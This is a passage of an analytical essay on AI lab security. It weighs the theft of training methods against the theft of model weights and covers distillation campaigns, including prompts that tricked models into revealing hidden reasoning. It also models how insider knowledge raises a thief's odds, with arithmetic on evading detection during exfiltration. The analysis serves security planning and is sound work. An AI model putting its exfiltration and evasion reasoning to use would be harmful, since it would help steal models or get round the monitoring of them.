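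Anthropic's later speed-up has other possible explanations. The evaluation organisation METR attributes 80 percent of the recent acceleration in the company's research to help from AI. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, thinks AI's share is below half after accounting for the extra computing that Anthropic gave its researchers. If either is right, the delay is weaker evidence of how hard a method is to master. The three explanations could all be partly true, and they are hard to separate using data from outside the company.

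A recipient that lacks chips or engineers can still benefit from a stolen recipe. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues point out that it could sell the recipe to someone better equipped, or use part of it to fill a specific gap. For instance, a small team could apply a technique for the later stages of training to a model whose weights are free to download, which costs far less than training a model from scratch.

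### Knowing what failed

Most of a leading developer's computing goes into finding out what works. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on computing for research and development in 2024. Only about $500 million of that paid for the final training runs of models it released. The rest went to experiments, basic research, generating artificial training data and similar work. Epoch AI infers that a competitor who learns what works could replicate the results for a fraction of the original cost. The estimate covers one company in one year, though DeepSeek's spending looks similar, since its final run cost a small part of its total hardware budget.

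A recipient with the complete recipe avoids the leader's mistakes by following it. Knowing what failed helps most when the recipient has only part of the recipe or wants to improve on it. Suppose a team has ten plausible ideas for fixing a problem, only one of which works, and each test costs $10 million. Testing them in random order takes an average of 5.5 tests, or $55 million, to find the right one. An informant who can rule out five of the failures reduces the average to three tests, or $30 million. One who can name the successful idea reduces it to one confirming test, or $10 million. Ruling out five failures therefore saves $25 million on average, a little over half the $45 million saved by knowing the answer.

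Failed experiments also take up researchers' time. Tadepalli uses a simple model from the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, in which the rate of progress is proportional to (research labour)^0.55 × (research computing)^0.45. If a leak let a rival skip half its experiments, the effect would be the same as doubling its research computing, and progress would speed up by a factor of 2^0.45, or about 1.37. If the leak also saved half of the researchers' time, progress would be twice as fast. The exponents are assumptions, and no informant is likely to know about half of a rival's future mistakes, but the example shows why a list of failed experiments is valuable.

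Negative results can mislead, however. Davidson notes that some techniques have little or no benefit in small experiments, or even do harm, and become useful only with more computation. If a laboratory tested such a technique at small scale and gave up on it, a researcher there would honestly tell a rival that it does not work. A bug in the code can lead to the same false conclusion. To know how far to trust a report of failure, the recipient would have to ask how large the experiment was and how many times the team tried.

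### How long does a secret last?

A technique stops giving an advantage when competitors have it too. They may read about it in a paper, hire someone who used to work on it, or discover it themselves.

OpenAI released a preview of o1, the first prominent reasoning model, in September 2024. The company said it had used reinforcement learning to teach the model to reason, but it withheld the details and hid the model's raw reasoning from users. In January 2025, DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model with comparable results on many tests, and published its weights and a paper describing its method. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* lists the question of how DeepSeek seemed to catch up so quickly, with less training computation, among the big debates that depend on software progress.

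Four months is probably near the short end of the range, because the secret behind o1 was unusually easy to detect. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite the concept of reasoning models as an example of what outsiders can easily notice and reverse-engineer. Anyone who used o1 could tell that it spent longer on hard problems, and OpenAI's announcement had confirmed that the approach worked. Competitors would get no such hint about a subtle adjustment to pretraining that leaves no trace in the finished product. OpenAI had also been working on the method before it released the model, so an informant could have given a rival a head start of more than four months.

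Discovering a training technique independently often takes little computation. Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, listed 36 pretraining techniques behind two leading open models, Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, and estimated how much computation the original researchers used to develop each. About half of the techniques required no more computation than training GPT-2, a small model from 2019, or no more hardware than eight H100 chips. All the experiments in the paper that introduced the transformer took about 4 × 10¹⁹ operations, on one machine with eight chips. A training run of 10²⁶ operations uses 2.5 million times as much computation.

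Barnett's figures understate the computing needed to rediscover a technique. They cover only the experiments that researchers reported, so they leave out failed attempts, and proving that a technique still works at full scale may take far more computing. Among techniques that needed a significant amount of computation, the amount grew about 2.5-fold each year. Barnett could also study only techniques that had become public, so his list would omit any that a company has kept secret for years and nobody else has found.

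The gap between leading models and their followers is another rough guide to how long a secret lasts. On the scale that Ho and colleagues built, the ten most capable models of late 2025 were within about 0.2 units of one another, while the frontier advanced by 0.55 units a year. That puts all ten within four or five months of one another. Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025* concludes that any frontier capability is likely to be widely available in less than a year, in open models that run on a personal computer. But a follower can match a capability without learning the leader's secret, by using a different technique, more chips or the leader's published outputs, so the secret may last longer than the lead in capability.

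Followers also benefit because matching an existing model takes less computation over time. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), from the nonprofit Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), estimates that the least training computation used to reach a given level of capability fell by a factor of roughly 16 to 60 a year between 2023 and 2025. This is much faster than the other estimates, partly because it includes the later stages of training. At those rates, the computation needed to match an existing model halves every two to three months. A recipient that wants only to reach today's level could save as much computation by waiting that long as by stealing a technique that halves the amount needed, but waiting is no substitute for the technique if the recipient wants to overtake the leader.

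Anthropic appears to believe that its secrets would still be of some use to competitors. When METR studied how far AI was speeding up the company's research in autumn 2026, Anthropic used its right to remove confidential information from the published findings. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that the company removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, and said it was withholding details that "could accelerate other AI developers". A company loses little by withholding such details, so the removals don't show how much Anthropic thinks competitors would gain from them.

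How long a stolen technique stays secret can matter more to the recipient than its multiplier. Suppose a developer spends $1 billion a year on training, at a steady rate, and steals a technique with a multiplier of 1.3. The developer saves about $230 million a year for as long as it would otherwise have lacked the technique. If another company publishes the method after four months, as DeepSeek did with reasoning models, the theft has saved about $77 million. If nobody publishes it for two years, the theft has saved about $460 million. A technique with a multiplier of two would save more per year, but only about $167 million in total if it became public after four months.

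## Is losing the recipe worse than losing the weights?

Which loss is worse depends mostly on who gets the recipe or the weights. A recipient that can train frontier models gains more from the recipe, because it can reuse the methods in every later model. Without that ability, a recipient gains more from the weights, which it can use immediately. A state with a lot of computing power can use both, and the answer then depends largely on how much the stolen model speeds up AI research.

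### What the weights give a thief

A thief who steals the weights has a working model almost immediately. *Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) lists only two other requirements, computers to run the model and knowledge of its architecture. Running a model costs far less than training one. RAND cites reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, but puts the cost of running a model at under half a cent for about 750 words. A one-terabyte model fits in the memory of 13 H100 chips, whereas training a frontier model might take 30,000 of them for three months.

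A thief can also change the model. Developers train their models to refuse dangerous requests, and they watch for misuse and close offenders' accounts. Banerjee points out in *Why Steal Model Weights?* that a thief could remove the refusals by fine-tuning, which means training the model a little further on new examples. The developer cannot monitor the stolen copy or switch it off. The thief can also use the copy to write training data for other models.

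The weights file reveals little about how the developer made the model. The sizes and arrangement of its tables of numbers show much of the architecture, and according to Banerjee, a thief learns that "but not much else". The file does not contain the mix of training data, the settings of the training run or the ideas that failed. Banerjee makes an exception for models trained on the company's own internal documents, since a thief might get secrets out of such a model by asking it questions. A reader of the post doubted that today's models were trained on such documents.

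The thief doesn't get the next model either. It can train the stolen one further, but only with methods it already has.

### Which should a company protect first?

RAND gave two reasons for studying weights before anything else. First, the weights combine the results of the computing, data and better methods that went into the model. An attacker who cannot get the weights could train an equivalent model, but would have to supply all of these. Second, weights are easier to protect. Many researchers and engineers need to know the architecture, and it can leave the company "in the mind of an engineer". Most people who use the weights only need to run the model, so the company can give them an interface that prevents copying. Ease of protection is a good reason to spend money on protecting weights first, but it does not show that losing them does more harm.

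Brass-Gershovich and colleagues, two of whom also worked on the 2024 report, consider some algorithmic secrets "in some respects, more strategically valuable than any single model", because a thief can apply a method to several generations of models and adapt it to its own hardware. They add that this is true only of a thief with enough computing power, data and engineers. They leave each company to decide which of its secrets are worth protecting. A company could reasonably, for example, protect its weights against foreign intelligence agencies but its secrets only against individual professional hackers, they say.

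In *Situational Awareness* (2024), an essay about the race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner argued that protecting algorithmic secrets was more urgent than protecting weights. He wrote that companies should have begun protecting the secrets "starting yesterday", and that weights would need the same protection as models approached human-level ability. He thought that stealing GPT-4 without its recipe would do little for China because the model was not powerful enough to matter much. But American laboratories were already developing the methods for building AGI, he argued, and a spy could collect them years before the finished model existed.

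Aschenbrenner estimated that these secrets could be worth as much to China as 10 to 100 times more computing power, depending on how far ahead the American laboratories are. He assumed that training efficiency grows by half an order of magnitude, or about 3.2 times, a year, so a tenfold advantage takes two years to build and a hundredfold advantage takes four. He expected leads of that length because the leading companies had stopped publishing their methods. He also expected developers to run short of training text, after which a rival without the new methods could not catch up just by adding chips.

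Such a lead has not appeared. *Situational Awareness a two year scorecard* (2026), a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, graded this prediction "wrong" because Chinese models that anyone can download were only three to six months behind the best American ones. At Aschenbrenner's rate of progress, a four-month lag amounts to a factor of about 1.5, not 10. The writer concluded that locking down secrets and weights "buys time, not denial". A commenter replied that investors were still putting large sums into the leading companies, so they evidently expected the lead to be worth something.

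The small gap is weaker evidence against Aschenbrenner than it looks. He predicted a large lead "unless they instantly leak the algorithmic secrets", and he thought the laboratories were leaking them. A small gap could mean that secrets never mattered much, or that rivals obtained them. He also wanted a lead long enough to make a very powerful system safe, which he thought one or two years would allow but one or two months would not.

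Secrets probably matter less than chips, which are harder to obtain, to a recipient that has hardly any chips, but China has large data centres. Aschenbrenner guessed that American export controls made computing about three times as expensive for Chinese laboratories, and noted that a threefold efficiency gain from leaked methods would cancel this out.

### The AI 2027 forecast

*AI 2027*, published in April 2025, is a scenario in which AI takes over most AI research during 2027. *Security Forecast* (Dean, 2025) estimates how well the leading American company would protect its weights and secrets in that scenario. It adapts RAND's five security levels and requires a 95 percent chance of stopping each class of attacker. For weights, the company must prevent a theft in under two months. For secrets, it must keep the attacker from getting more than one kilobyte of the month's ten most important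 kilobytes of research information.

Dean considered secrets much harder to defend than weights. By his figures, a thief needs to move about two terabytes a month to steal the weights but only one kilobyte to steal the secrets. He called this a difference of around a million times, but it is about two billion. He also estimated how many employees would have broad access to recent secrets and how many of them would be leaking to China.

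| Date | Security level for weights | Security level for secrets | Employees with broad access | Employees leaking to China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | 2 | 1 | 1,000 | 5 |
| December 2025 | 2 | 2 | 1,500 | 10 |
| December 2026 | 3 | 2 | 2,000 | 20 |
| April 2027 | 3 | 3 | 300 | 3 |
| December 2027 | 5 | 5 | 100 | 0 |

In the scenario, these informants do not close the gap, and China stays about six months behind until it steals the weights of the best American model in early 2027. Dean therefore expected secrets to leak more easily than weights, but he made the theft of weights the turning point. He expected a theft partly because of a poll at a security workshop in November 2024, where 21 of 27 respondents agreed that a state would most likely steal a frontier American model's weights before 2030.

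It is too early to test the forecast's main event. The State of AI Report's *AI predictions for 2027* (2026) still lists the theft of a closed model's complete weights in an AI-led cyberattack as a possibility for 2027. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), a self-assessment of some of the scenario's other predictions, found that measurable progress had run at about 65 percent of the predicted pace. It also found that the top American companies were closer together than expected, within two months of one another instead of three to nine. It did not grade the security levels, and outsiders have no way to count the informants.

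Dean correctly predicted that Chinese companies would keep releasing their models openly. He also expected China to start merging its AI companies into one national project around the middle of 2026, but in September of that year American agencies were still accusing six separate companies of copying American models. The alleged method was distillation, which the forecast didn't mention.

### Copying a model through its answers

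Distillation means training one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. A company sends the teacher many questions, records the answers and trains the student to answer similarly. Developers routinely distil their own models into smaller and cheaper versions. A competitor can do the same to any model that is on sale without an insider or a break-in, though this usually breaches the terms of use.

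The six companies were DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI. SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026) reports the agencies' claim that these companies had extracted billions of tokens, the pieces of words that a model reads and writes, since late 2024. The companies allegedly bought access through resellers who hid where the requests came from, spread their questions over many accounts and tricked models into writing out reasoning that developers try to keep hidden. MiniMax allegedly switched to a new Claude model within 24 hours of its release. PC Gamer's *White House's claim that China is engaged in deliberate industrial scale campaigns* reports that China's embassy had already rejected a similar accusation from the White House as "pure slander".

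People disagree about how much distillation has helped. The agencies called it a "critical core" of the companies' strategy. Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* found that companies' use of Claude varied widely. MiniMax had made over 13 million exchanges and Moonshot over 3.4 million, but DeepSeek had made so few that they would have "a negligible impact" on its next model. SecureWorld reports that DeepSeek's distillation fed its V3 and R1 models. But most of the American models it lists as DeepSeek's targets, such as Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-5, came out months after V3 and R1, so they could only have contributed to later versions.

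Distillation probably helps mainly with the later stages of training, since ten billion tokens would be less than a thousandth of the roughly 15 trillion on which DeepSeek trained V3. A company that distils still needs its own pretrained model, and the chips and engineers to produce it. Moonshot's Kimi K3, released in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion weights. The agencies say Moonshot trained it partly on answers from Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. The head of Arena, a company that ranks models, told The Information that K3 suggests Chinese laboratories "might actually just be really good at developing models", which could be true even if Moonshot also used Claude's answers.

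Distillation is a partial substitute for stealing weights. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, wrote in April 2026 that the copies do not match the originals' full abilities, according to the Washington Examiner's *China is conducting industrial-scale espionage to steal US AI technology* (2026). The developer can also resist distillation by closing accounts or limiting the number of questions, and the agencies suggest secretly giving suspected distillers worse answers. Martindale (2026), in *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks*, adds that companies may find it harder to stop a competitor from buying other customers' conversations with a model.

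A thief with the weights doesn't face these obstacles. It can ask the model as many questions as its computers can handle, read all of the model's reasoning and see the probability it assigns to every possible next word, which teaches a student model more than the chosen word alone. It can also distil a model that the developer hasn't released. A company that only wants to imitate a model already on sale has much less reason to steal the weights.

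Distillation is a poorer substitute for the recipe than for the weights. Developers who train a student model to answer like a teacher model do not learn how to make a better teacher. If they can copy a particular skill, such as writing code, from the teacher's answers, they may no longer need its recipe for that skill, but they still need new methods to get ahead of the teacher.

### Free models nearly as good

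Open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, have also reduced what a thief gains from stealing weights. When the open-weight model Kimi K3 appeared, it tied with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in Arena's general text ranking (Axios, *China's open-weight Kimi model stuns AI world with frontier-level results*, 2026). Cloutier, Kan and colleagues write in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (2026) that K3 and Z.AI's GLM 5.3 can do many of the coding and other tasks that made Anthropic's models so profitable. Banerjee argues that if free models are only a couple of months behind, stolen weights add little value.

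The gap is probably more than a couple of months, and it varies with the test. Epoch AI reported in May 2026 that the best open-weight models had been four months behind the best closed ones on average since January. *How far behind are open models?* compared results on 17 tests and found a gap of four to six months on tests with public questions and eight to ten months on tests with private ones. The private tests may be more reliable, because developers can't train models on questions the developers haven't seen.

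However, strong free models can make a stolen recipe more useful, because the recipient can apply its techniques for the later stages of training to those models. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues think even individuals could afford to do this. A secret about those stages therefore has more potential buyers than it would if all the best models were closed.

### Four recipients compared

A company may well notice the theft of its weights, though this isn't certain, and a recipe passed on in conversation leaves even less evidence. In a workshop poll that Dean used, ten participants gave a 47 percent chance that, if a state stole frontier weights in 2027, the American government would learn of it within a month. Banerjee suggests training a model to respond unusually to a secret passphrase, so that the developer can try the phrase on any online service it suspects of running a stolen copy. This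 does not work if the thief never lets outsiders use the model.

Neither loss is reversible. By 2024, RAND had identified one or possibly two leading models that had leaked irreversibly, citing leaks from Meta and the French company Mistral. A developer whose model leaks can recover commercially by releasing a better one. That does less to prevent misuse, because an old model that can help make a weapon can still do so. A recipe loses value only when it goes out of date or others discover it too.

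The table applies the same four criteria to each recipient. Its entries are judgments based on this evidence and on the assumption that the recipe is fairly complete.

| Recipient | What it has | Immediate use | Lasting use | Would the victim notice? | Can the victim make the loss good? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Criminal group without a cluster | Weights | High, on rented chips | Falls as free models catch up | Perhaps, especially after a ransom demand | Not if the group publishes the file |
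| Criminal group without a cluster | Recipe | Very low, except to sell | Very low | Unlikely | Little harm to repair unless the group sells it |
| Company with a modest cluster | Weights | High in private, risky in public | Some, as a source of training data | Perhaps, if outsiders can use the model | Partly, through the courts and newer models |
| Company with a modest cluster | Recipe | Some, on a free model | Moderate | Unlikely | Only as the recipe ages |
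| Rival frontier laboratory | Weights | Low, since it has a similar model | Low | Perhaps | Mostly, with the next release |
| Rival frontier laboratory | Recipe | Some, in current training | High | Unlikely | Only as the recipe ages |
| State with large compute | Weights | High | High if the model speeds up research | About even odds within a month | Hardly, while the model remains useful |
| State with large compute | Recipe | Some, in current training | High | Unlikely | Only as the recipe ages |

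The case for protecting weights first is clearest when the thief is a criminal group. At $3 an hour per chip, 16 rented H100s cost about $35,000 a month, which a serious gang could easily afford. The group gains the stolen model's lead over the best free one. For hacking, the UK's AI Security Institute put that lead at four to seven months, according to Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026), and in October Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put it at six to seven. With half a year's lead over ordinary criminals, the group could do a lot of damage if defenders were counting on that time to repair their software.

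A company with a modest cluster has the most trouble using stolen weights openly. If it sold access to the model, it could be sued, and it would compete with a developer that has more chips and lower costs. Banerjee doubts that even a state like Russia could make money this way. A stolen technique is safer for the company to use, because customers see only that its own model has improved. But the company may not train at a large enough scale to get the full benefit.

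For a rival frontier laboratory, the recipe is clearly worth more than the weights. If the top American companies are within two months of one another in capability, stolen weights would give the rival a model much like its own and a serious legal problem. The other company's methods could still be valuable, because the two companies may be good at different things. The rival also has the chips, data and engineers to use a new method quickly.

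### When the stolen model can do research

A state would gain a lot from stealing either the weights or the recipe. Its intelligence agencies could use the weights immediately, while the recipe would help its developers for years. But if the model can speed up AI research, its weights may be more valuable than the recipe. Aschenbrenner worries most about the theft of a model that can automate AI research, because even a country far behind could use it to build the next model.

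Suppose a state's methods are L months behind the leader's, and the leader has an unreleased model that makes its research m times as fast. The gap between them is measured in months of progress at the speed of research without the model. If the state steals nothing, the gap after t months is L + (m − 1)t. If it steals the weights, both sides work at the same speed and the gap stays at L. If it steals the whole recipe, the gap falls to zero and then grows to (m − 1)t. Stealing the weights therefore leaves a smaller gap than stealing the recipe once t is greater than L/(m − 1).

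| Speed-up from the model (m) | Gap after a year if the state steals nothing | Steals the weights | Steals the recipe | Steals both | Time until the weights are worth more |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 8.4 months | 6 months | 2.4 months | 0 | 30 months |
| 2 | 18 months | 6 months | 12 months | 0 | 6 months |
| 5 | 54 months | 6 months | 48 months | 0 | 1.5 months |

The table assumes a starting gap of six months, as in Dean's forecast. If AI makes research only 20% faster, the recipe stays worth more than the weights for two and a half years, by which time much of it would be out of date, but the weights become worth more within weeks if AI makes research five times as fast. This supports Aschenbrenner's order, secrets first and weights later. Dean expected a twofold speed-up by December 2026 and a fivefold one by April 2027, but the AI Futures Project found in early 2026 that the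 actual speed-up was behind schedule.

Two simplifications in the calculation make losing the weights look worse relative to losing the recipe. It assumes the state has no useful research model of its own, although the state could download a free one that is several months behind. It also leaves out the possibility that a state with the recipe and enough chips could train a similar research model, perhaps within a few months, and stop the gap from growing. On the other hand, it assumes the state learns the entire recipe, which no single informant is likely to know.

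### Losing both

Banerjee notes that an attacker who can steal the weights has probably taken many of the secrets too. Hackers with enough access to copy a huge file may also be able to read the company's code and internal documents.

The recipe and the weights are worth more together than apart. Someone with only the recipe must pay for a full training run and may get a detail wrong without knowing it. If they also have the weights, they can check their results against a finished model, and they can continue training the stolen model instead of starting from nothing. Someone with only the weights has a model that slowly falls behind newer ones. With the recipe, they would also know how to improve it and build its successor.

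A passive insider could supply the recipe while hackers take the weights. If the company discovered the break-in, it might secure its servers, release a newer model and believe it had limited the damage. It could not tell from the records of the break-in that a researcher had also explained how to train the next model.

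## How much does it help an attacker to know how the weights are guarded?

Inside knowledge could make a capable attacker several times more likely to steal the weights, because the attacker would know where to look, which defences are weak and what would set off an alarm. The attacker would still need skill and equipment, and inside knowledge helps least against defences that would hold even if everyone knew how they worked. A typical researcher knows only part of what a thief would want to know.

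The harm a passive insider does by describing the defences depends on how much she improves a thief's chances of stealing the weights. Nobody has published a measurement of this for AI companies, so the best guides are simple arithmetic, nuclear practice and the history of large robberies.

### What the informant adds

An informant saves the attacker from searching for the weights. A large company may have thousands of computer systems, only a few of which hold them, and every system the attacker explores gives someone another chance to notice him. Suppose the weights could be in any of 20 places and each search carries a 5 percent risk of discovery. An attacker who searches in random order needs 10.5 searches on average and has about a 61 percent chance of finding the weights before anyone notices him. If he knows the right place, he needs only one search, and his chance rises to 95 percent.

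An informant can also point out the weakest way in. The attacker needs only one route to the weights, but may not be able to tell from outside which routes are weak. The IAEA notes in its guide on insiders that an insider can choose the most vulnerable target and the best time to act. An insider who only talks can tell the attacker both. At an AI company, a good time might be when staff are moving systems to a new data centre and unusual activity attracts less attention.

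The IAEA's *Security of Nuclear Information* (2015) helps states identify information that could weaken nuclear security if it got out. One of its examples is a plant's physical protection plan. Attackers who had the plan would know the barriers in their way, the number of guards and their weapons, and roughly how long reinforcements would take to arrive. They would also know where the important targets are and what protects them. The IAEA concludes that such knowledge makes an attack more likely to succeed, but does not estimate by how much.

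### An attack in five stages

A rough estimate is possible if the theft is treated as a series of stages, all of which must succeed. For example, the attacker might have to get into the company's network, find the weights, gain permission to read them, copy them without anyone noticing and get the copy out. If the stages are independent, the chance of success is the product of the chances at each stage:

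P = p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × p₄ × p₅

Modest improvements at several stages of an attack can greatly raise its overall chance of success, as an example with invented numbers shows. If each of five stages has a 50 percent chance of success, the whole attack succeeds about 3 percent of the time (0.5⁵). Now suppose an informant explains where the weights are, who can read them and what the company watches for, which raises the chance at three of the stages to 80 percent. The attack then succeeds about 13 percent of the time (0.8³ × 0.5²), roughly four times as often, though it still usually fails.

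| Case | Without inside information | With inside information |
|---|---|---|
| Information helps at one stage | 3.1% | 5.0% |
| Information helps at three stages | 3.1% | 12.8% |
| Information helps at all five stages | 3.1% | 32.8% |
| One stage has a fixed 1% chance, and information helps at the other four | 0.06% | 0.4% |

The last row shows the value of one strong defence that does not depend on secrecy. If one stage stops 99 in 100 attackers regardless of what they know, an attacker with perfect knowledge of the other four stages still has at most a 1 percent chance of getting through all five.

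Information is also of little use to a weak attacker. If his chance of success at each stage is only 0.1, he succeeds once in 100,000 attempts. An informant who raises that chance at three of the stages by the same proportion as before, to 0.16, improves the attacker's overall odds to about one in 24,000.

The assumption that the stages are independent matters a great deal. Suppose half of all attackers are experts with a 0.8 chance at every stage, and half are beginners with a 0.2 chance. The average chance at each stage is still 0.5, but 16 percent of attacks succeed instead of 3 percent, because an attacker who passes the first stage is probably an expert. The calculation also assumes a single attempt. If an attacker could make five independent attempts without alerting the company, his chance of at least one success would be about 15 percent without the informant and 50 percent with her,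 though in practice a failed attempt may well alert the company.

### A race against the guards

Most barriers only delay a determined intruder. People who design physical protection therefore ask whether, once he is detected, the remaining barriers will hold him for longer than the guards need to reach him.

Suppose the guards reach the target 300 seconds after the first sensor detects an intruder. On the route they expect an intruder to take, the barriers beyond that sensor take 360 seconds to break through, so the guards arrive a minute before the intruder. But an informant knows of another route where the barriers take only 240 seconds. An intruder who learns of it can reach the target a minute before the guards, even if nobody has tampered with the barriers.

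Knowing how to avoid a sensor can help an intruder just as much. Suppose the 360 seconds of delay come from four barriers of 90 seconds each, and he can get through the first without setting off the alarm. Delay before detection doesn't help the defenders, so only the remaining 270 seconds count, and the guards arrive 30 seconds late.

These examples assume that the alarm works instantly, that the guards always take 300 seconds and that they stop the intruder once they arrive. Real response times vary, so at a site with a one-minute margin the guards would sometimes arrive too late even without an informant. The examples also count only the time to reach the target, which may be all a saboteur needs, but they leave out the time a thief needs to get out.

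Nearby guards can't respond to a break-in if nothing alerts them. *The Perfect Heist* (Lafleur, Purvis and colleagues, 2015) describes the 2003 burglary of the Antwerp Diamond Center, where a police station stood within 200 feet of the entrance. The thieves defeated the vault's seismic, heat, light and motion sensors, and nobody discovered the burglary until a concierge came to open the vault on Monday morning.

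The same race takes place over a network. A thief sending out a one-terabyte model at one megabyte a second needs 11.6 days. If an alarm goes off after one day and the company needs two more to investigate and cut the connection, the thief gets only about a quarter of the file. But if he knows enough about the company's normal traffic to avoid an alarm until the end of the tenth day, he finishes copying about ten hours before the company cuts the connection.

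### What robbers have gained from informants

*The Perfect Heist* comes from Sandia National Laboratories, a US government laboratory that works on nuclear security. Its researchers studied robberies because attacks on nuclear sites are too rare to provide much history to learn from. There is also little public history of thefts of frontier model weights.

Lafleur and colleagues examined 23 large heists and attempted heists of cash, gold, jewels and art, and identified 27 insiders. They classed 20 as active and non-violent, six as passive and one as violent. Eleven had helped under threat, and the threats were often against their families.

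Sandia's categories are broader than the IAEA's. Lafleur and colleagues count customers and tenants as insiders, and many of the passive insiders they describe did not know they were helping. The Antwerp building manager, for example, gave blueprints to the thieves' leader, apparently thinking he was an ordinary tenant. Before a bank burglary in Nice, a neighbour of the burglars' leader let slip that the vault had no alarm.

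*Heist Insiders* (2016), a set of educational cards from Sandia National Laboratories about people involved in heists, includes three passive insiders who acted knowingly.

| Heist | Informant | Information | Other help | Reported payment or expected share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Central bank, Fortaleza, Brazil, 2005 | Former security guard | Measurements between the vault and a building the thieves had rented | None proven | About $2.1 million of $84.6 million |
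| Lufthansa cargo terminal, New York, 1978 | Cargo agent | Security procedures, and the date and location of the cash | Invented a security rule that kept the goods there over a weekend | $2 million of $29.1 million |
| Securitas cash depot, Tonbridge, England, 2006 | Cash administrator | Details of the abducted manager and probably a hand-drawn map | Obtained hidden-camera footage inside the depot | About $11 million of $107.4 million |

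Only the Brazilian guard clearly fits the IAEA's narrower definition, and the police suspected that he had done more than talk. The cargo agent and the cash administrator took an active part as well as giving information, which suggests that an informant may not stay passive for long. The three men's shares ranged from about 2.5 to 10 percent of the total, so the robbers evidently valued their help, but the agent and the administrator were paid for more than information.

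The Brazilian case also shows how long some knowledge stays useful. The guard had worked for a security firm that the bank dismissed in 2000, five years before the robbery. The thieves were digging a 700-foot tunnel to the vault, and the distance had not changed. An AI company can change passwords and permissions in a day but cannot easily move a data centre, so knowledge of the site would stay useful for longer.

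The thieves in the Brink's-Mat gold robbery in London had recruited an employee of the depot. A security supervisor there later recalled, "They told me how to get into my own vault." But the thieves couldn't open the inner vaults, because the man who held the combinations had recently changed them and was so frightened that he couldn't remember the new ones. They took the gold in the outer vault instead, worth $85.9 million in 2012 dollars.

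These heists cannot show how much an insider raises the chance of success. Sandia National Laboratories' *Sandia report draws lessons learned from 'perfect heists' for national security* explains that the researchers picked heists for their value, innovation and complexity, and that insiders played a role in most of them. Eighteen of the 23 heists succeeded. A fair test would need a comparable set of heists without insiders, including many failures. Lafleur and colleagues also think they probably missed some unwitting insiders, because published accounts seldom mention them.

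Inside help is risky for the thieves too. A person they try to recruit may go to the police, and Lafleur and colleagues suggest this is why they found only three recruited insiders. People who know an insider may also give the plot away later. A jealous sister-in-law turned in the Brazilian guard, and friends of the Lufthansa agent testified against him.

### Kerckhoffs's principle

In 1883 Auguste Kerckhoffs published a set of requirements for military ciphers. One of them, which engineers now call Kerckhoffs's principle, is that a system should stay secure even if the attacker knows everything about its design except the key.

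The principle is practical because many people have to know a design, which takes years to replace, while only a few need the key, which they can change quickly. AES, a widely used encryption method, has been public for a quarter of a century. Its shortest keys have about 3.4 × 10³⁸ possible values. A machine that tried a trillion keys a second would need about 10¹⁹ years to try them all, and knowing how AES works does not reduce the number of keys to try.

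Suppose an AI company encrypts its stored weights and releases the key only when two people approve. A researcher who describes this arrangement tells a thief little of use, because the thief still needs the key or the help of two approvers. In the five-stage calculation, a strong stage like this keeps the thief's overall chance low. But encryption in storage cannot always protect the weights, because a computer usually has to decrypt them to run the model.

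### Flaws, people and routines

Few security systems follow Kerckhoffs's principle completely, because most have unrepaired flaws. Knowing about a flaw is a little like having a key, but the company may not realise there is anything to fix.

The Antwerp vault had several such flaws. Its motion detectors had no way to detect that someone had covered them, and the building's cameras recorded to tapes kept on site. The managers had refused to let an insurer evaluate their security, possibly because they knew about some of the problems. A criminal who had noticed the weaknesses years earlier told the eventual leader of the burglary about them. If the managers had fixed the flaws, his tip would have been worth much less.

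Learning about a minor flaw can help an attacker find a serious one. The IAEA's *Information Security for Nuclear Security* (2024), a draft revision of the 2015 guide, treats a weakness in an unimportant system as sensitive information if it would indicate the same weakness in an important one. It also notes that details that seem routine to a plant's operator may show an adversary a weakness to exploit. A researcher who complains to a friend about a badly configured test server could therefore reveal more than she realises if the company set up its other servers the same way.

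Defences that depend on people are even harder to make public. In the Securitas robbery, an informant helped the thieves find out about the depot's manager. Posing as police officers, they abducted him and threatened his family. He gave them details of the security and persuaded a guard to open the gate. Encryption could not have protected the manager. Lafleur and colleagues found that the three most common ways of defeating security measures all exploited the system's reliance on people.

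A company can make some routines harder to exploit by making them random. Suppose a guard can check only one of four doors each night. If he follows a fixed schedule, an intruder who doesn't know it has a three-in-four chance of choosing an unchecked door, while one who knows it can always choose one. If the guard picks a door at random each night, even an intruder who knows he does this has only a three-in-four chance. But a company can't make everything random. An informant may know which manager approves requests without reading them, and that manager is likely to keep doing so.

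### Planning for an informed attacker

American nuclear rules require operators to plan for attackers who know enough to identify the particular equipment or locations they need for a successful attack. The design basis threats in the Code of Federal Regulations, which describe these attackers, also allow for inside help.

The assumption has a basis in law. In 2005, Congress told the NRC to consider help from employees and attackers with "a sophisticated knowledge of facility operations", among other factors. In the resulting rule, *Design Basis Threat*, the commission says its wording on inside assistance covers both.

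Nuclear authorities nevertheless keep the details of their defences secret. The IAEA's 2015 guide recommends giving sensitive information only to people who need it for their work, and the agency's guide on insiders lists confidentiality rules among the measures a plant can use. The NRC publishes a general description of the attackers, but restricts details such as their weapons and ammunition to cleared people with a need to know.

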